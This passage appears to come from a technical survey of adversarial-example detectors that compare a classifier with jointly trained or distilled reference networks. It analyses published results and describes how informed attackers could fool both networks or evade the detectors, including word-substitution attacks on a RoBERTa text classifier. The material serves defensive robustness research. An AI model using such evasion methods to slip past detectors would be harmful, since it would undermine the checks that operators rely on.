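The label *y* is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For a single image, the target's loss is lowest when its output *t* is (*y* + *r*)/2, halfway between the label and the reference's current output *r*. The gradient for the target's raw scores is 2*t* − *y* − *r*, whereas training on labels alone gives *t* − *y*. The invented example below has three classes (cat, truck and ship) and applies one step of size 1 directly to the raw scores for a picture of a cat. A real step changes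 the weights and moves the scores only indirectly.

| | Target | Reference | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | (0.50, 0.10, 0.40) | 0.60 |
| After a step on labels alone | (0.74, 0.18, 0.07) | (0.70, 0.08, 0.23) | 0.30 |
| After a step of mutual learning | (0.73, 0.16, 0.11) | (0.78, 0.07, 0.15) | 0.18 |

Training on labels alone brings the two networks' outputs closer, because both move towards "cat". Mutual learning brings them closer still, partly because it also passes on the probabilities given to wrong classes. The reference gives "ship" a probability of 0.40, so the target's probability for "ship" rises slightly, whereas a step on labels alone would have lowered it. If two networks come to share such second choices, it may be easier for an attack to push both to the same wrong label, which the label rule would miss. Zhang and colleagues did not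 test their networks against attacks.

They did find that in six pairings on CIFAR-100, every network was more accurate than when trained alone, by 0.3 to 3.7 percentage points. Two ResNet-32 networks reached 71.2% and 70.8%, up from 69.0%. (The paper's table prints the first gain as 1.20 points, but subtraction gives 2.20.) Even a network with 36.5 million weights gained a little from a partner with 0.5 million, so a defender could probably train a large target beside a small reference without making the target less accurate.

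Zhang and colleagues don't report an agreement rate, but they found that mutual learning made outputs much less confident. The average entropy of a ResNet-32's output on the training images was 1.71, compared with 0.26 for a network trained alone. If these values use natural logarithms, they correspond to spreading the probability evenly over about 5.5 and 1.3 classes, respectively.

This complicates the argument that models with matched outputs will also agree on labels. The argument assumes that the distance between the outputs is smaller than the models' confidence gaps. Mutual learning reduces the distance, but it probably reduces the gaps too, so label disagreements won't necessarily fall as fast as the distance does.

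### How much matching raises agreement

The best measurements come from Bhojanapalli and colleagues, although they compare networks from separate runs. Label disagreement fell not only on CIFAR and ImageNet but also on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), from 14.3% to 8.5%, and on iNaturalist (photographs of species), from 27.0% to 21.7%.

They also measured half the L1 distance between the models' probabilities, after dividing each model's probabilities by its largest one. On CIFAR-100 this measure fell by a third, from 37.2% to 25.0%, about as much as label disagreement did. On iNaturalist it fell only from 71.3% to 68.1%, so matching may help the label rule much more than the probability rule on some data. Adding a term that rewards confident outputs reduced label disagreement on CIFAR-100 slightly further, from 17.7% to 17.1%, which fits the point about shrinking gaps.

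*Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* reports that, on an advertising dataset, training two networks to match each other's predictions cut the average difference between retrained models' predictions by 35%. Averaging the predictions of two separately trained networks did about as well but takes twice the computation at each prediction.

The two networks need not learn from the same examples. Prastalo and Jablonka compared three degrees of overlap between the partners' training data, using the same matching loss:

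- With no overlap, label changes between retrained models fell most on most datasets, but accuracy dropped by more than five percentage points on two of them.
- With about 40% overlap, label changes never increased, and accuracy collapsed on one dataset.
- With identical data, accuracy collapsed on that same dataset, and label changes increased on another.

Separate training data might also help a detector by making the networks' weaknesses differ more, but the study did not measure this effect.

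Starting weights also affect how often networks disagree. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 networks the same starting weights but no shared loss, label disagreement fell from 8.0% to 5.7%, roughly the same proportional drop as output matching produced on CIFAR-10 with a different network. A test of matching therefore has to hold the starting weights constant, or at least give every reference its own random start.

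### The missing direct comparison

Whether matching is worthwhile depends on how it affects *q*, and there is little evidence on this. No study on arXiv appears to have trained one reference independently and another by joint matching, tested both with the same target, and reported false alarms and joint fooling for each, though one may exist elsewhere.

Joint training changes the target as well as the reference, so a difference in detection between jointly and independently trained pairs could come from either model. With one additional ordinary training run, a researcher could train a target and a reference together, then train a second reference alone on the same data from new random weights. Both references would serve the same target, so the difference between their bypass rates at the same false positive rate would show the effect of training the reference jointly.

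Several published experiments come close to testing whether an attack on one jointly trained network fools its partner. *Knowledge Distillation Beyond Model Compression* (Sarfraz, Arani and Zonooz, 2020) compared networks trained on labels alone with networks trained to imitate others by nine methods, including mutual learning. On CIFAR-10, mutual learning raised accuracy for all eight architectures, by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points. The study also tested how attacks transfer between networks trained by different methods. But it kept only the more accurate network from each mutually trained pair, so it didn't test attacks between partners.

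Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, found that attacks on the target (the teacher) fooled an independent student 44.2% of the time and distilled students 48% to 52% of the time. This is evidence that imitation passes on weaknesses, but the teacher did not learn from the students, and the study did not include a detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, built a detector and found that removing its KL term left detection about the same but made the reference less accurate. Both of their references started as copies of the target, so neither was independent.

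The closest test of joint training itself is in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*. Bui, Le and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10. In the uncoupled version, each network learns from clean images and from attacks on itself. In the coupled version, the networks are linked through attacks instead of outputs, so each also receives attacks on its partner. If a network correctly labels an image made to attack its partner, the loss reinforces that answer, and if it is wrong, the loss pushes its probabilities towards being equal for all classes.

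The table shows how the pairs did under a 20-step attack with an L∞ size of 8/255. The attack appears to target the average of each pair's two outputs. The last row shows a pair given ordinary adversarial training as if it were one large model.

| Training | Both right | Exactly one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoupled | 36.1% | 13.7% | 50.3% |
| Coupled through attacks | 39.9% | 10.7% | 49.5% |
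| Trained as one model | 24.0% | 30.0% | 46.0% |

Coupling improved the pair's classification but not its detection of attacks. If the first network is the target, the second also misclassified 89% of the attacks that fooled the target in the uncoupled pair and 90% in the coupled pair. The two networks may have given different wrong labels to some of these attacks, so *q* could be lower than these figures. When the attack aimed at only one network, the other classified about 58% of images correctly on average, whether or not the two were coupled.

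The pair trained as one model would raise more alarms, since exactly one network was right on 30% of attacked images. Its networks were easier to fool individually, with 31% to 33% accuracy under direct attack, compared with about 40% for the uncoupled pair. Bui and colleagues do not report how often the networks in any pair agree on clean images, so the pairs' false positive rates under the label rule are unknown.

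They also tried a version meant for detection, which drops the term that strengthens correct answers and puts five times the weight on equalising wrong ones. The pair's accuracy on clean images rose from 76% to 86%. This detector flags an image when the two networks' average output has high entropy, rather than comparing their outputs. They report an AUC of 0.934 even against attacks that could change each pixel value by only 1/255. But none of these attacks tried to keep the entropy low, which an informed attacker could do by pushing both networks towards the same confident wrong answer.

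Liu and Lau (2021) extended mutual learning in *Mutual Adversarial Training* so that networks share what they learn from adversarial inputs. Accuracy under a 100-step attack was about 8% higher than with ordinary adversarial training. Their aim was robust classification, not detection. Such a pair might miss the attacks that still succeed, as the jointly trained pair in the linear example did, depending on how often the networks agree on a wrong label.

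### Sharing the later layers

TREATED, a text detector by Zhu and colleagues, couples its references through shared layers. They describe a dilemma in using reference models: models that agree on clean text have similar parameters and share much of what they have learned, including their vulnerabilities, so attacks transfer between them, but models different enough to prevent this transfer can't be relied on to agree on clean text.

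A text classifier first passes each word through an embedding layer, a table that assigns every word a list of numbers. An attacker can't change those numbers by small amounts, as one can with pixels, but can replace or misspell words, which changes the numbers that the later layers receive. Because text attacks enter the network at the embedding layer, Zhu and colleagues split the target's embedding layer into several parts and build one reference on each part. All the references share the layers that follow and are trained jointly. The detector raises an alarm when they disagree.

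The shared layers should keep agreement high on clean text, while a replaced word affects each part of the embedding differently. The pair (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) in the linear example has the same structure. They treat the feature that varies in clean data the same way but differ on the features the attacker changes.

Zhu and colleagues compared this design with references that they trained separately in the standard way. The classifiers had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones in two datasets, SST-2, where reviews average 17 words, and IMDb, where they average about 200. The attack, PWWS, replaces words with synonyms. The targets were an LSTM (which reads a text word by word), a small convolutional network (CNN), and RoBERTa (a large pretrained language model).

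| Task and target | *p*, separate | *p*, TREATED | *q*, separate | *q*, TREATED | *p* − *q*, separate | *p* − *q*, TREATED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, LSTM | 0.705 | 0.795 | 0.647 | 0.378 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| IMDb, CNN | 0.784 | 0.872 | 0.314 | 0.081 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| IMDb, RoBERTa | 0.842 | 0.884 | 0.548 | 0.501 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The difference *p* − *q* is the detection rate minus the false positive rate, and it is zero for a detector that raises alarms at random. On SST-2, the separately trained references were barely better than a random detector.

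In all three cases *p* rose and *q* fell, so agreement on clean inputs does not always bring agreement on attacks. A defender could not get the same result by adjusting a threshold, which moves *p* and *q* in the same direction. The result seems to depend on which parts of the models are coupled. Sharing the layers that interpret a review helps with clean text, and keeping the embeddings separate helps with attacks that work through the embeddings.

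In an ablation, the researchers replaced the split references with separately trained ones and changed nothing else. The result was similar for three other attacks on the IMDb CNN: TextFooler, which replaces words; DeepWordBug, which changes characters; and TextBugger, which does both.

| Attack | Detected, separate | Detected, TREATED | False positives, separate | False positives, TREATED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
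| TextFooler | 63.6% | 96.0% | 15.8% | 5.2% |
| DeepWordBug | 70.5% | 96.2% | 18.2% | 5.2% |
| TextBugger | 66.2% | 96.3% | 15.9% | 6.0% |

With one attack per 1,000 inputs, about 1.8% of alarms would be correct for TREATED on TextFooler, compared with 0.4% for the separate references.

The gain may be smaller than these tables suggest, because the separate references disagree surprisingly often. The target CNN misclassifies 10.7% of IMDb reviews. Two references with that error rate could disagree on at most 21.4% of reviews, even if they never misclassified the same one. The separate references disagreed on 21.6%, so either they were less accurate than the target or there were more than two of them. The paper does not say how many there were. With two classes, if any two of three references disagree on 10.7% of inputs, the three will not be unanimous on about 16%. A defender with one well-trained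 separate reference might therefore get fewer false alarms than this baseline did.

The tables are also somewhat inconsistent. For the CNN, *p* implies a false positive rate of 12.8%, while the detection results for the same attack give about 5%. For RoBERTa, *q* implies that the detector catches 49.9% of PWWS attacks, but another table gives 69.4% for PWWS and 49.9% for TextBugger. The RoBERTa value of *q* may therefore belong to a different attack, in which case the small improvement from 0.548 to 0.501 is weak evidence about PWWS. Even so, detection was clearly harder on RoBERTa. The detector caught 71.4% of attacks by Genetic, which evolves a population of altered sentences, but it also flagged 35.7% of clean reviews.

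The comparison is only indirect evidence about output matching, because TREATED has no loss term that penalizes differences between the outputs. TREATED also compares the references only with each other, not with the target's label. If an attack fools the target but every reference gives the correct answer, TREATED raises no alarm, although comparing the references with the target would have caught the attack. So *p* and *q* here are not quite the same quantities as those for a target and one reference.

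Most importantly, the paper tested no attack designed to evade the detector. Text attacks usually try many substitutions and keep those that bring the target closer to a mistake. An attacker who knew about the detector could also run the references on each candidate and keep only the substitutions that leave them in agreement.

*Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a reference that shares almost all of its network with the target. The reference is a second output layer on the target's last hidden layer, trained together with the first. For each class, the researchers find the class that attacks on it are least likely to produce, and they train the second output to give that class as a partner label. If the partner of "cat" is "ship", a clean cat should produce "cat" from the first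 output and "ship" from the second. The training loss also pushes the second output away from the partner label on adversarial inputs. The detector flags an input when the second output's label isn't the partner of the first's.

This makes it harder to attack by changing only the first label, because an attacker who turns "cat" into "dog" must also turn "ship" into the partner of "dog". Wang and colleagues report detecting up to 98.7% of attacks that make the target confidently wrong, while accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell by 2.1%. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows the scheme can search for both labels at once, and they add a connection between the two outputs to make that search harder. They mostly do not address attackers who know every parameter, saying that such attacks are nearly impossible to defend against.

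### Penalising agreement

Bagnall and colleagues reverse the sign of the matching term. Their five networks minimise

*J* = *J*ₑ + λ*J*ₐ,

where *J*ₑ is the average cross-entropy on clean images. *J*ₐ measures agreement on copies with random noise, as the average dot product of two networks' probabilities over all ten pairs. In a two-class task, two networks that both output (0.9, 0.1) have a dot product of 0.82, and outputs of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give 0.18. The dot product can't fall below zero, so the networks can't lower the loss forever by becoming more extreme, as they could with a negative KL term.

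The loss penalises agreement even when the shared answer is correct. Fully minimising it would make the five networks give five different labels to every noisy image, so at most one could be right. Training stopped far short of that, and the ensemble still classified 76.9% of noisy CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 81.6% of clean ones.

Each network ranks the labels, giving 0 to its most likely label, 1 to the next, and so on. The detector adds the five ranks for each label and takes the smallest total. It flags the image if this total exceeds a threshold, which was 2 for MNIST and 5 for CIFAR-10. If three networks put "truck" first and the other two put it third, the total for "truck" is 4, so the CIFAR-10 detector accepts the image even though two networks prefer another label. When the detector accepts an image, the ensemble outputs the label with the largest summed probability.

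These ensembles have no separate target, so joint fooling means that the ensemble accepts an image and mislabels it. The share of such images is calculated from the published detection rates and the accuracy on accepted images. In every row except the last, the attacker had full access to the networks but tried only to cause errors.

| Input | Flagged, MNIST | Wrong and accepted, MNIST | Flagged, CIFAR-10 | Wrong and accepted, CIFAR-10 |
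|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9% | 1.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| FGSM | 99.8% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Iterative gradient attack | 99.7% | 0.3% | 48.8% | 50.2% |
| DeepFool | 45.0% | 13.8% | 42.6% | 35.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 97.7% | 0.1% | 68.1% | 29.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner, uninformed | 3.4% | 17.0% | 6.4% | 46.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector did very well against the single-step attack but much worse against most of the others. DeepFool is the most worrying of these because its changes had an average L2 size of only 0.03, compared with 1.0 for the iterative attack.

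In the last row, the detector caught far fewer attacks when the attacker knew less, which seems odd at first sight. An attack that isn't tailored to these five networks may rely more on weaknesses that many networks share, so all five make the same mistake. In another test, a stronger uninformed attack reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 9.6%, with a detection rate of 7.0%, so the ensemble misclassified at least 83% of the altered images without detecting them. The alterations had an average L2 size of 3.3, which Bagnall and colleagues consider very high.

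Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack, which may explain much of the failure. Noise of up to 0.03 per value changes a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.96 in L2 norm, but the change is spread over 3,072 dimensions, so it is typically about 0.017 along any single direction. An attack with the same L2 norm can put the whole 0.96 along one harmful direction, about 55 times as much. Five networks can therefore learn to disagree on noise while all remaining vulnerable to the same harmful direction.

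The attacks that aimed for agreement as well as errors were less successful than their detection rates suggest. On CIFAR-10, adding the agreement term to the iterative attack let more images past the detector, but the share that was both misclassified and accepted hardly changed, going from 50.2% to 49.4%. With more weight on agreement, the detector flagged only 7.9% of the images, but the share that was misclassified and accepted fell to 37.4%. The term rewards agreement on any label, including the correct one, and the ensemble labelled many of the additional accepted images correctly. An attacker could avoid this problem by choosing one wrong class and pushing all five networks towards it.

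Rewarding disagreement can also produce differences that don't help. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) found that when an ensemble is trained on its combined performance, its members can appear more diverse than they are. For example, one member can add an offset to its outputs while another subtracts it, so they look different but their average stays the same. The paper reports that these ensembles generally do worse than ones whose members are trained independently. A detector that relied on this kind of disagreement would have more false alarms and no better protection.

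*DVERGE* (2020) shows that joint training can give ensemble members different vulnerabilities when the loss targets those vulnerabilities directly. Transfer between members fell during training, and by the end only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one member also made another wrong. That would be an excellent result against an uninformed attacker, but we can't infer from low transfer alone how the members would fare against an attack on both.

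## Student networks that imitate a fixed target

A defender who has to keep a target classifier already in use can't retrain it jointly with a reference, but can still train the reference as a student that imitates the target. Detection then depends on the student imitating the target well on ordinary images and badly on attacked ones.

### Rojas's student–teacher detector

*Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, adapts a method for finding defective products in factories, treating adversarial inputs as another kind of defect. In the original method, a student network learns to imitate a teacher network's responses to pictures of products without defects. The student imitates the teacher poorly on scratched or dented products because they look unlike the training pictures, so a large error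 serves as a warning.

The target, a ResNet-18, is also the teacher. Ten small students learn to reproduce its feature maps, which are grids of numbers it computes before choosing a label. Each position in a grid holds a list of 512 numbers, and training reduces the squared distance between each student's list and the teacher's. The students learn only from clean images and need no labels. Rojas used images attacked with FGSM to choose which version of the students' weights to keep, but says this step is not necessary.

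For one position, let *t* be the teacher's list, *s*ₙ the list from student *n*, and *s̄* the students' average. The detector computes two quantities:

*e* = average over students of ‖*s*ₙ − *t*‖²

*v* = average over students of ‖*s*ₙ − *s̄*‖².

The first, *e*, is the imitation error, and the second, *v*, is the variance among the students. The detector rescales each one by subtracting its mean on clean images and dividing by its standard deviation, then adds the results and averages over all positions. Suppose that on clean images *e* has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while *v* has a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.02. An image with *e* = 0.35 and *v* = 0.10 then scores 3 + 3 = 6, while clean images average 0.

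The variance affects both terms, because *e* = ‖*s̄* − *t*‖² + *v*. If the teacher outputs 4 and two students output 1 and 3, *e* is (9 + 1)/2 = 5, of which 4 is the squared error of the students' average and 1 is the variance. The score therefore gives extra weight to disagreement among the students.

Unlike the output matching in earlier sections, feature matching produces no student labels or probabilities, so the label rule doesn't apply and the threshold alone sets the false positive rate. Comparing features is also stricter than comparing outputs, because two networks can give identical probabilities while their features differ a lot. In a ten-class task, for example, the last layer of a ResNet-18 turns 512 averaged features into ten class scores, so the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting those scores. To avoid detection, an attacker has to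 change the target's features enough to change its label while keeping the students' predictions close to the changed features. However, harmless differences in features also add to the detection score on clean images, which can hide a small attack.

### Why the students have a different design

In the original factory method, the teacher and students share an architecture. Rojas gives the students a much simpler one, with four to six convolutional layers and a narrow field of view. Each list of features depends on a patch 7 pixels wide for MNIST and SVHN, 17 for CIFAR-10 and 65 for ImageNet.

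Rojas gives the students a different design from the teacher's because students with the same design might learn its weights as well as its outputs on clean images. They would then reproduce the teacher's response to an attack, like the copy (1, 3, 0) in the linear example, and the alarm score would stay low. Rojas presents this as speculation and doesn't test students that share the teacher's design, so it is unclear how much the mismatch helps.

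Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness in Teacher-Student Setting*, prove a theorem that suggests when such copying should happen. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose training inputs fill only part of the input space, such as a plane in three dimensions. When training has converged perfectly, each teacher unit that meets a technical condition has a matching student unit whose weights point in the same direction within the plane. The student's weights perpendicular to the plane can differ by any amount without affecting its output on the data, and they depend on their starting values.

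The linear example, whose clean inputs lie on a line, is a simple case of this. Real data vary a little in every direction. For such data, Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the angle between matching units that weakens where the data vary less. Their teacher's labels are correct by definition, so it has no weaknesses to pass on, but the same geometry should apply to an imperfect teacher. This suggests that a student with the target's architecture but its own random initialization will not necessarily copy the target's response to an attack that moves the input away from the data.

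### Attacks that ignore the detector

Rojas measured detection by the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate, counting only false positive rates up to 20%. Dividing this area by 0.2 gives the average detection rate over that range, which is 10% for a detector that guesses at random. The table shows this average for a 20-step attack on the target alone, with budgets measured in the L∞ norm. The last column gives results for the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's features are from the usual features of each class.

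| Dataset | Budget | Target's accuracy under attack | Detected by the students | Detected by the Mahalanobis detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16/255 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | 4/255 | 26% | 53% | 39% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 3% | 92% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 5% | 23% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.4% | 44% | 84% |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| ImageNet | 32/255 | 0% | 34% | 95% |

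On MNIST, the students detected changes that were too small to fool the target on most digits. On ImageNet, they did little better than guessing against an attack that fooled the target on every image. Rojas suggests that varied images make the mapping from images to features harder to imitate, and that larger students might do better. The Mahalanobis detector also had an advantage, because Rojas fitted part of it on FGSM attacks, while the students trained only on clean images.

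Rojas tests against informed attackers at a 10% false positive rate. At that rate, nearly all alarms would be false if attacks were rare.

### The informed attack

In this test, the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 0.1, or about 25/255. The attacker has 20 steps to fool the target while keeping the alarm score low. Rojas ran the attack with twelve weights on the detector, from 0 to 10. An attack succeeds if the target mislabels an image it had labelled correctly and the score stays below the alarm threshold.

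| Dataset | Success against the students | Success against the other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | None |
| SVHN | About 20% | Almost 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Very high | Very high |
| ImageNet | Very high | Very high |

The MNIST result is weak evidence about the students in particular, because the attack failed against every detector, even one based on a generative network that had been no better than guessing against uninformed attacks of size 16/255. The digits may be hard to attack within this budget.

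The students clearly outperform the other detectors only on SVHN. According to Rojas, this is because the other detectors mainly check whether the target's features look natural. An attacker can evade them by giving an image the features of a clean image from another class. The students also take the image itself as input, so they may predict features that differ from the target's. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it depends on how good the attack was.

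The thesis's description of the attack contains an inconsistency. It has the attacker minimise

*L*(*x′*, *y′*) − α · *s*(*x′*),

where *L* is the target's loss for a wrong class *y′* that the attacker wants, *s* is the alarm score and α is a positive weight. Minimising this expression would raise the alarm score. The printed update step moves in the direction that increases the expression, which lowers the alarm score but makes the wanted class less likely. The table compares these two versions with two that would work.

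| Version of the attack | Effect on the target | Effect on the alarm score |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the expression, as in the text | Towards the wanted wrong class | Rises |
| Increase the expression, as in the update step | Away from the wanted wrong class | Falls |
| Increase it, with the correct label as *y′* | Away from the correct label | Falls |
| Minimise it, with a plus sign before α | Towards the wanted wrong class | Falls |

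The results suggest that the program used one of the working versions. On CIFAR-10, the students detected an average of 84% of uninformed attacks of size 16/255 and 99% of those of size 32/255. An attack of size 25/255 that ignored or raised the alarm score would therefore have failed on most images, but the informed attack nearly always succeeded. If Rojas ran the same program on SVHN, a sign error does not explain the attack's low success rate there.

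A weak search is a more likely explanation. The attack took only 20 steps and had no random restarts, so it searched from only one starting point. Rojas argues that a longer attack would be impractical, since trying all twelve weights on one image takes about 100 seconds on a single graphics card. Using five times as many steps and five starting points would take about 42 minutes per image. An attacker who needs only one image to work could wait that long, even though it would be too slow for an experiment on thousands of images.

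Rojas's own tables indicate that the search missed easier attacks. An uninformed attack with an L2 size of 0.5 lowered the target's accuracy on SVHN from 95.9% to 29.6%, so it fooled the target on at least 66% of all images. The students' average detection rate against this attack was only 28%. Each increase in the false positive rate usually brings a smaller gain in detection than the last. If that holds here, the students caught at most 37% of the attacked images at the 10% false positive rate, and at least 63% escaped detection. At least 29% of all images therefore both fooled the target and escaped detection. This is about 31% of the images the target had labelled correctly, compared with 20% for the informed attack.

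The two budgets use different norms, but almost every change in the L2 attack must also have been within the informed attacker's budget, because a total L2 size of 0.5 allows at most 25 of an image's 3,072 values to change by 0.1 or more. An attacker who knows the detector should never do worse than one who ignores it, so the 20% figure is too low.

Step size may be part of the reason. The thesis's ordinary 20-step attacks use a step size of 2.5 times the budget divided by the number of steps. If the informed attack followed the same rule, each step changed every pixel value by 0.0125, an L2 change of about 0.69. The search would then have skipped the small changes that the students are worst at detecting.

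Tramèr's test, from the section on the two theorems, also suggests that the SVHN result is implausibly good. Subtracting the 10% false positive rate, the successful attacks and the target's clean error leaves about 67% of images on which the detector is robust to attacks of size 0.1. This implies that some classifier is right on about 67% of images under attacks of size 0.05. The target was right on only 3% under smaller attacks of about 0.03.

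### How closely students copy their teachers

Rojas's choice of architecture assumes that students with the target's design could copy it too well. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured how closely such students match a teacher when they learn from its output probabilities. They call this closeness "fidelity" and measure it mainly by the share of new inputs on which student and teacher give the same label. For a detector that uses the label rule, this share is *p*.

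A student can copy its target almost perfectly on simple data. Stanton and colleagues trained a small network on 200 MNIST digits, and it labelled 84% to 86% of test digits correctly. They then trained a second network with the same architecture on the first network's outputs for a much larger set of images. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test digits. The teacher was wrong on at least 14% of them, so the student must have copied more than 90% of its mistakes. As a reference, this student would raise almost no false alarms but would miss almost all of the target's ordinary errors.

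On harder data, the student remained quite different from its teacher.

| Task | Teacher | Agreement on new data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | One ResNet-20 | 77.2% |
| IMDb reviews | One LSTM | 86.5% |
| ImageNet | One ResNet | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | Five ResNets, averaged | 88.4% |

The ImageNet networks that Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained separately agreed on 84.8% of images, only 0.7 percentage points less than the student and its single teacher here. The two experiments used different training methods, so the difference may not be due to distillation. As a control in their own experiments, Stanton and colleagues also trained students to imitate a different teacher. On CIFAR-100, these students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Much of the agreement between a student and its teacher therefore comes from both being right.

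The researchers traced the low fidelity to the difficulty of training the student. A ResNet-20 has enough capacity to copy another ResNet-20 exactly, but the student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on only 83% after 5,000. Starting the student from the teacher's initial random weights did not change how often the two agreed on new images.

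The student copied the teacher more closely when it started near enough to the teacher's final weights. When the starting weights were 25% teacher and 75% random, the student ended up far from the teacher. At 37.5% teacher, agreement on the training images rose to nearly 100%. Rojas's worry about students that copy too well therefore seems most relevant to references that start near the target's weights, or to simple data such as MNIST with many training images. A student that starts from random weights is unlikely to become a close copy on harder data, even if it has the target's architecture. However, Stanton and colleagues matched probabilities, and matching features might produce closer copies.

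*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also reports that agreement between student and teacher never reached 100%, but finds that students that gained more accuracy from distillation matched their teachers better, at least on small datasets.

*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compared distilled students with networks trained on labels alone, all with the teacher's architecture and starting weights. The table shows how often each kind of network gave a different label from the teacher. The distilled students in the table were trained with 90% of the loss weight on imitating the teacher.

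| Task and network | Disagreement, trained on labels | Disagreement, distilled |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.3% | 15.1% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50, with altered training images | 19.6% | 13.6% |
| Spoken commands, VGGish | 14.4% | 11.4% |

The first row uses the same dataset and network type as Rojas's SVHN target. Distillation would have prevented only about 3,000 false alarms per million clean images there. It made a much larger difference in the third row, where the teacher had trained on randomly altered images, such as rotated or recoloured ones. That teacher fitted its training data less exactly, so its outputs differed more from the correct labels and gave the student more to imitate.

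The students mostly copied the teacher's mistakes. In the third row, distillation raised agreement by about 12 percentage points on images that the teacher got wrong. Those are 36% of the test images, so they account for about 4.3 of the 6 points by which disagreement fell. Roughly 70% of the alarms that distillation removed would therefore have been correct warnings of the teacher's mistakes. Mason-Williams and colleagues found the same tendency in image, sound and text models whenever students clearly became more like their teachers, and it grew stronger when the loss put more weight on imitation.

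### Disagreement on altered inputs

Agreement on clean images does not guarantee agreement on slightly altered ones. In *Faithful Knowledge Distillation*, Lamb, Brunel and colleagues (2023) define an adversarial disagreement example as an image that the student and teacher label the same, but that can be altered within the budget so that their labels differ. They searched for such alterations and measured the share of test images on which the two networks agreed before alteration and the search found no disagreement. The table gives this share for students trained by ordinary distillation.

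| Dataset | Smallest budget | Still in agreement | Largest budget | Still in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.025 | 96.3% | 0.2 | 68.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 4/255 | 86.8% | 20/255 | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 60% | 20/255 | 13% |

The students imitated their teachers on clean images but not on nearby inputs, which fits the theorem of Yang and colleagues. Including attacks in the distillation training preserved more agreement between student and teacher, up to 43% on CIFAR-10 at the largest attack budget.

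A low share in the table doesn't mean that joint fooling is difficult. Lamb and colleagues searched for inputs on which the networks differ. Every such disagreement would raise an alarm under the label rule, which seems encouraging for a detector, but an informed attacker searches for inputs on which the networks agree and the target is wrong. An image can have altered versions of both kinds within the same budget.

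Many of the disagreements probably also came from the student's mistakes. Adversarial training had made the teachers fairly resistant to attacks, and the search was designed to move the student away from the teacher's answer. When an attack fools only the student, the detector raises an alarm even though the teacher is right. An attacker could trigger such false alarms on purpose, for example to make a service block a legitimate client or to make its operators stop trusting the detector.

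### Weaknesses that pass to the student

The most direct measurement of how attacks on the target affect its students still seems to come from Ojha and colleagues. They found that attacks on a teacher fooled distilled students more often than they fooled an independent network. They attacked 5,000 ImageNet images and kept only the 85% or so that fooled the teacher. The teacher was a ResNet-50, and the students were ResNet-18s that learned from its probabilities or its internal features.

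The researchers checked whether distillation had made the students easier to fool in general by attacking a network other than the teacher and trying those images on the students. In this control, which used two VGG networks, the distilled and independent students were fooled about equally often. The distilled students had therefore inherited weaknesses specific to their teacher, even though they had never seen an attacked image or the teacher's weights.

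Inheritance also depended on architecture. It appeared in all three pairs of convolutional networks, including one pair with different designs, a VGG19 teacher and a ResNet-18 student. When the teacher was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, a convolutional student was no more vulnerable to attacks on the teacher than an independent network was. This partly supports Rojas's decision to use students with a different design from their teacher's, though all of them are convolutional networks.

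Suppose that 1,000 of a million ImageNet pictures are attacks that fool the target. If distillation lowers the false positive rate from 15.2% to 14.5%, as the figures from Bhojanapalli and Stanton suggest, it prevents about 7,000 false alarms. At the rates that Ojha and colleagues measured, it also raises the number of attacks that fool both models from 442 to between 480 and 520. The defender therefore avoids roughly 90 to 180 false alarms for each additional attack that fools both models. This is only a rough illustration, because the networks and training methods differed between these experiments. Attacks that produced two different wrong labels would still raise an alarm.

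The average increase may hide attacks that exploit inheritance much more effectively. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes adversarial inputs that fool a source model and models derived from it in the same way, but not models trained independently. They are meant to help owners recognise stolen copies of their models. Such inputs would be the worst case for a detector whose reference is derived from the target, because it would miss them while an independent reference would detect them.

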